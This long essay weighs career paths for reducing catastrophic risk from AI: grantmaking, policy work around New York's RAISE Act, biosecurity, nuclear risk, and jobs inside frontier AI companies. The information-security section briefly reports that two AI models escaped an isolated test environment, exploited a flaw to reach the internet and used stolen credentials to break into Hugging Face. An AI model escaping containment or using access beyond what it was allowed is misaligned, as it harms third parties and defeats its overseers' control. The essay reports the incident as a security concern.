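Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that most prioritisation research in effective altruism now compares interventions within a cause, whereas it used to compare whole causes. They also point out that AI doesn't fit neatly into the traditional categories of global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

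Few organisations offer this work as a full-time career. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, as has the Global Priorities Institute, which published papers on existential risk, AI and philanthropic decisions over seven years. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, no longer has the team that investigated such questions. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people, is one of the groups trying to fill the gap. It published over 20 papers in its first year.

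### From an idea to a decision

One of those papers described how a small group could use AI to seize power, and proposed ways to prevent it. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explained the danger on 80,000 Hours' podcast. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme concentration of power second on its list of problems. According to Forethought's fundraising page, *Donate*, 80,000 Hours told the group that its research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. A Forethought employee is now developing policy proposals and looking for people to work on ways to audit AI systems for secret loyalties.

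A paper could plausibly influence people's careers this way, but MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and now works at Forethought, so the new ranking is weaker evidence that the argument persuades outsiders. The ranking can reduce risk only if it changes what readers do.

Forethought also claims influence on the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Forethought writes in one place that its research "helped to catalyze" a fund of this kind, and in another that it "led to the creation of" the firm. The second claim is much stronger, and supporting it would require knowing whether Ralston would have started a similar fund anyway.

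The influence of strategy research is hard to prove because decision-makers read many papers, talk to many people, and may not remember what changed their minds. The known successes are a biased sample. Forethought cites early work on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others as evidence that research on neglected questions has a strong record, but a fair record would include ideas from the same years that nobody used or that misled people. A funder could produce better evidence by writing down its planned grants before reading a report, then comparing them with the grants it made.

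### What grantmakers do

Grantmakers recommend projects to a funder or a senior colleague, who usually has the final say. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives the fullest recent account of the job. It draws heavily on interviews with current and former staff of Coefficient Giving, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer.

Grantmakers judge both whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant can do it. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so grantmakers also speak to former colleagues and neutral experts. In AI safety, they seldom calculate cost-effectiveness and rely more on their own experience, their peers' opinions and the results of similar grants. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for information that would most quickly lead him to reject a proposal, which leaves more time for the strongest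 ones. Grantmakers can also fund only part of a plan, tie later payments to milestones, or encourage the applicant to ask for more money.

When deciding whether to renew a grant, a grantmaker can examine the grantee's record, but people may lose their jobs if the money stops. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because they hadn't taken in earlier warnings.

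Besides assessing projects, active grantmakers identify gaps, outline projects to fill them and look for people to run them. Julian Hazell did a version of this at Coefficient. He noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety, and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start one for practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

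In May 2026, the gaps Coefficient wanted to fill included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, warns that a grantmaker may persuade someone to apply for such a project, find during assessment that they are a poor fit, and have to turn them down. She thinks a separate group should decide what the field needs and write detailed plans, so that grantmakers only have to judge whether an applicant can carry them out.

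The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each published idea, and helps find someone to lead the project. This lets people who are good at spotting gaps contribute without founding anything. However, founders often have to change their plans, which may be harder for someone who didn't devise the original plan.

### How much one more grantmaker adds

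In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full-time worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If these grantmakers direct $1 billion in a year, the average is $17 million to $33 million per full-time worker.

In Coefficient's May 2026 recruiting post, managing director Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. He added that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If so, the new grantmaker's contribution is the benefit of spending the money sooner. If waiting a year makes the money 15% less useful, after allowing for any interest it earns, moving $30 million a year sooner is worth 15% of that, or $4.5 million.

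| What would happen to the $30 million without the new grantmaker | Gain from hiring |
|---|---|
| It waits one year and loses 15% of its usefulness | $4.5 million |
| It waits three years and loses 15% each year | $11.6 million |
| Colleagues spend it now and do 90% as much good | $3 million |
| Nobody ever spends it | $30 million |

The 15% is only illustrative, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years would choose a higher figure. Even $4.5 million is a large gain for one job, enough to employ 45 people for a year at $100,000 each. However, the donor and those employees deserve much of the credit for what they achieve.

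These figures assume that the new grantmaker chooses as well as whoever would otherwise have spent the money. In the one-year case, choosing 15% worse than their colleagues would cancel the whole benefit of spending the money sooner. This is a good reason for funders to be cautious about whom they hire, even when they have more money than they can investigate uses for.

A new grantmaker also needs enough good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back its grantmaking. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Muehlhauser reported in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre AI policy work, but years of searching had turned up only a few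 projects that met his team's standard.

If good proposals are scarce, the case for more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient gave 80,000 Hours an encouraging example, in which two researchers left a major AI company and founded an organisation with Coefficient's seed funding. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Hazell says many of the best examples are confidential. Outsiders therefore see a few successes but not how many attempts failed, so they can't estimate the average return.

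### Scott Alexander's objections

The blogger Scott Alexander had asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want this work. Hazell replied that the main shortage was of relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years' experience, who could manage others. When Coefficient advertised again in May, Alexander complained that such appeals lead thousands of capable people to apply, and that the organisation then rejects them all. He had stopped encouraging friends to apply.

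He also doubted that money had to sit idle. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

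Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, disagreed that grantmakers must be senior. He named four people his team had hired during or soon after university, all of whom directed a lot of funding within 18 months. However, the team can hire only a limited number of junior people before it needs more managers. Another reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, which makes their example less reassuring for other graduates. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers don't have to be senior, but that many bright applicants lack other qualities the job requires.

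On the five organisations, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good charity can still have a funding gap, including that Coefficient may have better uses for the money. He also argued that the comparison with temporary evaluators was misleading, because those evaluators mostly respond to applications, whereas his team's new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy development and active grantmaking, which take much longer.

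This is a fair answer, but it makes the $30 million figure a weaker measure of the work's value. According to Coefficient's own post, creating new projects takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals or renewing grants. A grantmaker who spends a year launching two excellent organisations may therefore move much less money than a colleague who renews large grants, and still do more good. Muehlhauser didn't explain why Coefficient couldn't also use temporary evaluators for simpler grants, which would leave its permanent staff more time to find founders.

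Coefficient extended its application deadline that May because it had received too few applications. The shortage fits the complaints about rejection if many people apply but few meet the standard. Muehlhauser has acknowledged that hiring rounds often end with too few suitable candidates, and that his team can spend only limited time assessing each applicant. Some of those rejected would probably have done well.

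### Political and philanthropic experience

Another criticism is that funders hire the wrong kinds of people. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, examined the public profiles of staff at five AI safety funders. Counting people with mixed backgrounds as fractions, he found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 political advocates. He argued that this led the funders to favour research over advocacy. He also found no one working on AI grants who had previously made grants at a mainstream foundation.

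He wanted funders to publish scoring criteria like those he had used to assess programmes for homeless people. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Grantmakers could overrule the scores if they explained why. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy rejected his group, its letter included doubts about the group's political skill but no score or explanation of how it had judged this.

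Most of the funders at least occasionally consult people with political experience. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview Philanthropy advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. One grantmaker warned that published targets can backfire, because a group paid for meetings with Congress might arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Muehlhauser has argued in his quick takes that most concrete progress in reducing the worst AI risks, such as export controls on chips, comes from years of work behind the scenes. That is a reason to fund quiet work as well as public campaigns, but much quiet work is also advocacy, and funders need political experience to judge it.

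The critic had a grievance, since these funders had declined to support his group and it had run out of money. His count also depends on how he classified people, and it can't show that the funders' grants were worse than an experienced lobbyist's would have been. But his concern about expertise is reasonable, because a researcher may not be able to tell an effective lobbyist from a confident one. Funders could gain some of the missing experience by hiring from other foundations. Longview's nuclear security programme, for example, employs Carl Robichaud, who spent a decade running grants in that field at the Carnegie Corporation.

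Grant proposals would be harder to score in AI policy than in housing, because nobody can count averted catastrophes the way they can count apartments. A funder could still ask two grantmakers to score the same proposals separately. If their scores often differed, applicants' chances would depend heavily on who read their proposals.

### What background the jobs require

Sources disagree about how much experience a grantmaker needs. 80,000 Hours says that applicants need at least a basic understanding of AI safety and ideally professional experience in the field, and that even entry-level jobs are hard to get. Its strongest recommendation is still to apply for any role that seems to fit. It also suggests starting in another job that builds knowledge of AI safety, such as evaluating projects or assisting a grantmaker. Muehlhauser is more open to recent graduates for general roles, but expects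 several years' experience for senior roles and for specialists in areas such as China or information security. Kim thinks the people best at seeing what the field needs have usually thought about it for years and are rarely willing to leave their important jobs.

People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Someone who has assessed budgets and teams at another foundation could probably learn fairly quickly to renew grants to established organisations. Deciding which new organisation the field needs requires much more knowledge of AI safety, and persuading someone to leave a good job to found it requires contacts that most newcomers don't have.

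Formal training is scarce, though Kim is developing a grantmaking course for BlueDot, and Constellation's Astra fellowship has included projects linked to grantmaking. 80,000 Hours suggests that candidates read published grant reports and consider how they would have evaluated the projects. Candidates can test their judgment more strictly by writing down what each new grant is likely to achieve and checking a year later.

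## Careers in government and policy

Governments can compel a company or laboratory to change what it does, whereas strategy researchers can only advise and grantmakers can only fund people who want their money. The people who shape how governments use this power include civil servants, legislators and their aides, think-tank researchers, and advocates who lobby officials or campaign in public.

### From an idea to an enforced rule

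A law usually goes through five steps. First, someone puts the problem on the agenda by persuading a person with power that it deserves a law. Drafters then turn the idea into legal text, and legislators, officials and lobbyists negotiate over it. If it passes, civil servants implement it by hiring staff, writing detailed regulations and collecting information. Finally, investigators and lawyers enforce it.

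A proposal that fails at any step achieves little. Even a brilliant drafter, for example, can do little for a bill that no legislator will sponsor. If a proposal has a 50% chance of getting through each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth, its overall chance is about 0.6%. Someone who raises the chance at the weakest step from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance, while raising one of the others from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth.

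### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Two state legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, put New York's RAISE Act on the agenda. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a memo in which Bores called for companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and spent nearly a decade in the technology industry. He told reporters that opponents therefore can't dismiss him as someone who doesn't understand AI, according to News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*. Outside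 advocates also helped, including the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which supported the bill throughout the session.

Lawyers in the state Attorney General's office helped directly with the drafting, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Early amendments removed two of Bores's four demands, outside audits and whistleblower protection. His office said state labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

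Both houses of the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the hardest negotiation came afterwards. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. The governor, the legislative leaders, their staff and the bill's sponsors settle these changes in private (New York Focus, *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, 2024). In her approval message, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She proposed replacing its text with an almost exact copy of California's AI safety law, SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

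| | Legislature's bill | California's law, the governor's starting point | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, but the developer must report its risk assessment |
| Smaller models trained to copy a frontier model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
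| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The sponsors also won some wording changes. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), developers must report an incident if they reasonably believe it has happened, whereas California requires a report only when it definitely has. Safety plans must explain in "detail" how a company will handle each risk, not just describe its approach. An aide who understood the technology could have made a real difference here, because most legislators have no time to argue over single words.

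The people who wrote California's law may have influenced New York's more than most people in Albany did. Hochul could copy their text because it was finished and had already survived the AI companies' lobbying in California. A think-tank researcher who drafts usable legal text may therefore influence laws elsewhere. In contrast, California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits, but neither state's final law requires them.

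Implementing the RAISE Act has created new jobs. The law set up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman to help run the law, and he was DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Large developers must send the office a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months. Its staff will also publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law, and the department can add reporting requirements by regulation. Officials at DIGIT could therefore recover some of what the sponsors lost in negotiation, or they could collect the filings and do little with them.

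Technical researchers also have a role in this step. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans.

New York Attorney General Letitia James will enforce the law. In September 2026 she invited workers at AI companies to report dangerous conduct confidentially, and on 17 November she announced a unit to lead enforcement. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit is hiring attorneys. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and the prospect of an investigation may deter companies more than the fine, but only if the unit has people who can tell a serious safety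 failure from a minor one.

An estimate of what this work achieved has to subtract what California's law would have done anyway. Most large US developers already had to comply with that law from January 2026. New York added faster reporting, reports of suspected incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and an office with power to make rules. An aide who spent a year on the New York bill can claim part of the credit for those additions, but not for the whole law. The effect would be larger if other states copied the additions. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which does require independent audits.

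### Skills, citizenship and security clearance

Newcomers often misjudge who has power. Victoria Houed, who spent a year as a technology fellow in the office of the Speaker of the House, told Roll Call that the loudest politicians on social media usually weren't the ones making decisions. She learned that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service matter more than good ideas (Roll Call, *Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Another fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, had been briefing congressional staff for a nonprofit and felt odd recommending policy without having worked in Congress.

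Most policy jobs require people to write quickly and clearly for non-experts, stay on good terms with people who disagree, and be patient with partial victories. Someone who would have seen the final RAISE Act as a defeat would probably be unhappy as a legislative aide. Technical knowledge helps most when few colleagues have it, as in a legislator's office, and least on a team that already has several engineers.

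Many of these jobs also have legal restrictions. US federal agencies hire citizens almost exclusively, and a security clearance nearly always requires citizenship. Clearance can take many months, and investigators examine a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and drug use. EU institutions generally recruit citizens of member states. In the UK, the clearance needed for much national security work usually requires at least five years' residence. People who can't meet these conditions can still work for many think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, some of which sponsor visas.

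A congressional aide has to be in Washington, and an EU official usually has to be in Brussels. US state governments are an option for people who live elsewhere. According to MultiState, state legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. Legal 500 reports that thirteen new state attorneys general will take office in January 2027, some of whom campaigned on AI safety and other consumer issues. New attorneys general often bring in new staff, and few state jobs require federal clearance.

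### Policy fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies for policy work. Its fellows then spend up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Applications for the 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

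In a recruitment advert, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that more than 80 fellows have taken full-time placements since 2022, with another 35 in 2026. It claims a 100% placement rate and says that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service. The high placement rate is unsurprising because the fellowship exists to arrange placements, and it doesn't measure an applicant's chances of getting in. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) lists over 150 "fellows placed", but that figure counts moves into policy across all of Horizon's programmes.

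TechCongress, which placed Houed, is in its eleventh year and has sent 140 technology experts to congressional offices. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call that two thirds of them moved into public service or nonprofits afterwards. If half of those roughly 93 people would have made the move anyway, the fellowship redirected about 47 careers, or four or five a year. Neither programme has published a comparison with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would be a much better test.

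A fellow whose salary comes from outside the office usually fills a post that the office would not have paid for, so they may displace another applicant to the fellowship but will seldom displace an existing aide.

People who can't yet move to Washington can apply to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's part-time, remote Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring, training and career grants of up to $100,000. Horizon's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* reports that the second group had 45 participants and that the programme had approved 15 grants.

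### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the article, critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from more immediate rules for technology companies and towards long-term risks. They also pointed to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

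Horizon replied that its fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

Donors who pay for fellows to work in legislative offices can influence a legislature without directly controlling anyone. If a donor offers free AI specialists and nobody offers free specialists in housing, AI will probably get more of an office's attention. Fellows may also hope for a later job at an organisation with the same funder, and so be reluctant to offend that funder.

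While Congress employs so few experts of its own, the alternative may be worse, because offices that can't find experts may turn to company lobbyists, who have a much more direct interest in the answers they give. Moore started TechCongress because, as a House staffer, he struggled to find experts on complicated technology questions. He modelled it on a programme through which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation sends health professionals to Congress, so the practice is not unique to AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, similarly argues that the US government lacks the expertise to write good technology policy.

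Programmes could reduce the problem by publishing every placement and its funding, and by keeping fellows away from bills that affect their donors' investments. Congress could remove most of it by paying for its own specialists. New York pays for DIGIT through compulsory fees on AI companies, so an unhappy company can't withdraw its funding. The Binghamton centre relies partly on donations, so it could face the same criticism as Horizon.

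### Careers in biosecurity

Biosecurity policy staff write rules for dangerous experiments, plan vaccine stockpiles, and work out how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders. They work for health and defence departments, the World Health Organization, and research groups such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Brian O'Neil took a Georgetown master's degree in biological threats and infectious diseases because he wanted to move towards policy. He then became a Horizon fellow, working first at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, before a placement in the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

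Many useful biosecurity jobs have little to do with policy. Detection teams need molecular biologists, statisticians and software engineers to find unfamiliar genetic sequences in wastewater. Suppose an outbreak doubles every four days, and a monitoring system detects it once one person in 1,000 is infected. Making the system ten times as sensitive would bring the warning forward by log₂(10) × 4, or about 13 days. Officials would still have to act on the warning, so a more sensitive system is worth more in a country with a good response plan.

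Developing and producing protective equipment requires industrial designers and manufacturing engineers. A reusable mask that filters well in a laboratory does little good if it is too uncomfortable for a nurse to wear all day or no factory can make millions a month. Teams that develop germ-killing lights also need people who can run safety trials and get approval from regulators. Someone with experience in medical devices or logistics may be more useful here than another policy analyst.

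In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would shrink from 82,000 staff to 62,000, which left experienced public health workers competing for fewer federal jobs. Newcomers have more ways to enter the field in 2026, however, including the new MATS biosecurity track. Horizon, most of whose fellows have worked on AI or biotechnology, also has its largest group yet. These are temporary training places, so they are weak evidence that permanent jobs will follow.

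### Careers in nuclear risk

Governments own nuclear weapons and employ most of the people who can affect the risk of nuclear war. Diplomats negotiate limits on arsenals, and defence officials decide how quickly missiles can be launched. The legislative aides with the most influence on this risk usually work for the committees that oversee defence and foreign affairs. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna employs inspectors who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nonprofits such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Arms Control Association study and promote policies, and often employ people who used to work in government.

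Physicists and engineers can build instruments that detect nuclear material or confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. Seismologists help identify secret nuclear tests. Other engineers work to make early-warning systems more reliable, since a false alarm could start a war. Most of this work takes place in government laboratories and the armed forces, so citizenship and security clearance requirements limit who can do it more than they do in biosecurity.

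Nuclear policy offers fewer openings to outsiders than AI safety does. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest funders of nuclear policy nonprofits, decided in 2021 to stop funding the field. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification experts therefore have less treaty work, but any new agreement would need people who still know how inspections work. A young specialist may spend years preparing for negotiations that never happen, but if talks do begin, they may be one of very few qualified people.

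### Policy or technical research

Michael Dickens argues that policy work and advocacy on existential risk from AI are much more neglected than technical research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) says he wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doubts that researchers will work out how to prevent extinction in time. His two favorite ways to reduce the risk are talking to policymakers about it and writing legislation.

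The 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical AI safety workers could be consistent with his claim about neglect, because the second group includes operations staff, fieldbuilders and researchers who never speak to a legislator. Suppose only 100 of them are advocates. If doubling the number of advocates would reduce the risk as much as doubling the number of technical researchers, the formula k/S implies that the next advocate reduces it six times as much as the next technical researcher. If doubling the number of advocates would reduce the risk only a sixth as much, the next advocate and the next researcher reduce it equally.

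Dickens calls campaigning for a pause the least bad plan, but he admits he has no strong argument for it and does not expect it to work. He considers the New York and California laws far too weak to prevent extinction, though he thinks reporting rules could expose dangerous conduct and build support for stronger measures. He is choosing where to donate, and a donor can switch causes next year much more easily than a lobbyist can become a machine learning researcher.

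Policy workers have particular trouble telling whether they made a difference. Bores ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in June by about 39% to 35%. Political groups focused on AI spent over $27 million on the race, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* finds their effect hard to determine. His opponent was already the favourite, and the industry's adverts against Bores may have made him better known. An aide has little hope of proving that one briefing changed a clause when even an election with a counted result and large published spending is hard to explain.

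Feedback on policy work also comes slowly. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about eighteen months before its duties begin, and many more years may pass before anyone can judge whether it prevented harm. A technical researcher often learns within weeks whether an experiment worked, but it can also take many years to learn whether the result makes AI safer.

Politicians can undo much of what policy workers achieve, while published research is much harder to undo. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order can't override state laws the way an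 act of Congress can. Still, a federal statute or a court ruling could cancel years of policy work in New York State.

Advocates can also make agreement harder. The RAISE Act began as a bipartisan bill, according to News Ghana. When Hochul announced its implementation in September 2026, she accused Trump of ignoring AI safety and criticised Republican leaders in Congress for leaving town early. Her remarks may have pleased New York voters, but they gave Republicans in Washington a reason to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause. Advocates who need votes from both parties have good reason to find sponsors in both before seeking publicity.

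People should usually choose between the two paths based on personal fit, since nobody knows how their average effects compare to within a factor of six. Some people can combine them. The UK's AI Security Institute employs technical researchers inside government, where their test results can reach ministers directly, and DIGIT will need people who can tell whether a company's safety plan would work.

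## Working inside a frontier AI company

Laws such as the RAISE Act leave most AI safety decisions to the companies that build the models. Employees of these companies can therefore affect the risk in ways that officials and advocates can't, though nearly all of them also help build more powerful AI.

An employee can lower the risk by doing safety research on the strongest models, protecting those models from theft, writing the company's safety rules, arguing against a dangerous release, or warning the public. The same person may raise the risk by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, or by working for a reckless company whose promises sound more believable because respected safety researchers work there. High pay and enthusiastic colleagues can also gradually change employees' judgement, and confidentiality rules can keep them from telling outsiders what they know.

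### Safety research

According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), some safety jobs at these companies are probably among the most valuable anywhere. Researchers there can study models that nobody outside has seen, with more computing power and better information about how the company trained them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered a safety technique but has arguably sped up AI development too. It made models easier to control and much more useful, which attracted investment in stronger ones. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of research on making AI do what people want reduces risk on balance, but experts disagree about which research does.

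A safety team can achieve little if the company doesn't give it enough resources. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team. In spring 2024, several senior safety staff left, citing a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the promised computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Some outside researchers are now getting similar access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a deal that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices and internal systems, though Anthropic employees are not allowed to tell them about model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. If such arrangements spread, researchers will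 have less reason to join a company's own safety team, except to do work that changes how the company trains its models.

### Information security

Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to help with requests it used to refuse. As models become more capable, criminals and hostile states have more reason to steal their weights, which helps explain why nearly half of AI companies' job postings list security skills. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, which makes security one of the few jobs someone could reasonably take at a company they distrust.

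Stronger AI gives defenders less time to fix security flaws. Suppose a company takes ten days to repair a newly discovered flaw and attackers need thirty days to exploit it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for eight days. Defenders can also use AI to work faster, but a hurried repair can crash a system.

Security teams also have to contain their employer's own models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July. They found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have caught the escape sooner.

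AI will probably take over much of the routine security work, such as scanning code for known flaws. The remaining jobs may favour people who can decide which passwords and tools an AI agent should have, spot unusual behaviour in its logs, and shut it down in an emergency. Someone who has designed secure systems or responded to hacks at a bank has relevant experience, and could also use it at a government AI institute.

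Protecting a company's secrets can conflict with warning the public, because security staff also investigate leaks. An applicant who wants to protect model weights from foreign spies should find out whether the job also includes examining colleagues' phones in leak investigations.

### Policy roles

Some policy staff write the company's own safety rules. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the safeguards it should have before building more capable models. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind the following year. If so, a few people at Anthropic affected the safety rules of three companies. But these rules are easier to weaken than laws, because a company can change its own rules when they become expensive.

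Other policy staff lobby governments, and their employer's interests limit what they can propose. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and promoted privately in 2026. The draft would have cancelled most of the main AI laws in New York, California and Illinois. The federal government could have stopped a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days.

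After heavy public criticism, Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws. The changes it had described when Wiblin wrote would still not let states halt training. Because Anthropic had promoted the bill privately, most of its staff had little chance to object beforehand. Someone who joined Anthropic to strengthen regulation could have ended up defending a bill that abolished the RAISE Act.

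### Capabilities and business roles

80,000 Hours advises people to avoid capabilities work, and the sales, marketing and fundraising jobs that help fund it, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders.

One anonymous expert it quotes is less worried. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the total and might learn things that are later very useful for safety. But if a year of those 6,000 people's work raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each person's equal share would be 1.7 in a million, or about 14,000 expected deaths. That is slightly more than the number of lives $1 million saved in the most optimistic row of the worked example.

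80,000 Hours also suggests that people who fine-tune existing models speed up progress less than those who train larger ones. This advice is now outdated. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Developers have since made much of their progress by training models further after their initial training.

A more ambitious defence is that a responsible company should stay ahead of reckless ones, so making it stronger makes everyone safer. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in 2026 partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) explains how the argument for staying ahead can be used to justify one compromise on safety after another. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all,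 then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

### Williams's chemist

Another common defence of harmful jobs is replaceability, the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams tested it in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with an imagined chemist, George, who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research more keenly.

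Anyone who judges actions only by their results should apparently tell George to accept the job, because his family would have an income and weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. George would have to abandon one of his deepest convictions because of how another man would behave, which Williams called an attack on George's integrity.

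The argument for accepting also depends on facts that Williams stipulated. Suppose George would advance the weapons by 6 units a year and his rival by 10. Accepting prevents 4 units of harm a year if it keeps the rival out of weapons research altogether. But if the rival finds another weapons job, or the laboratory would have left the post empty, George adds 6 units. Accepting therefore reduces the expected harm only if the probability of keeping the rival out is above 60%.

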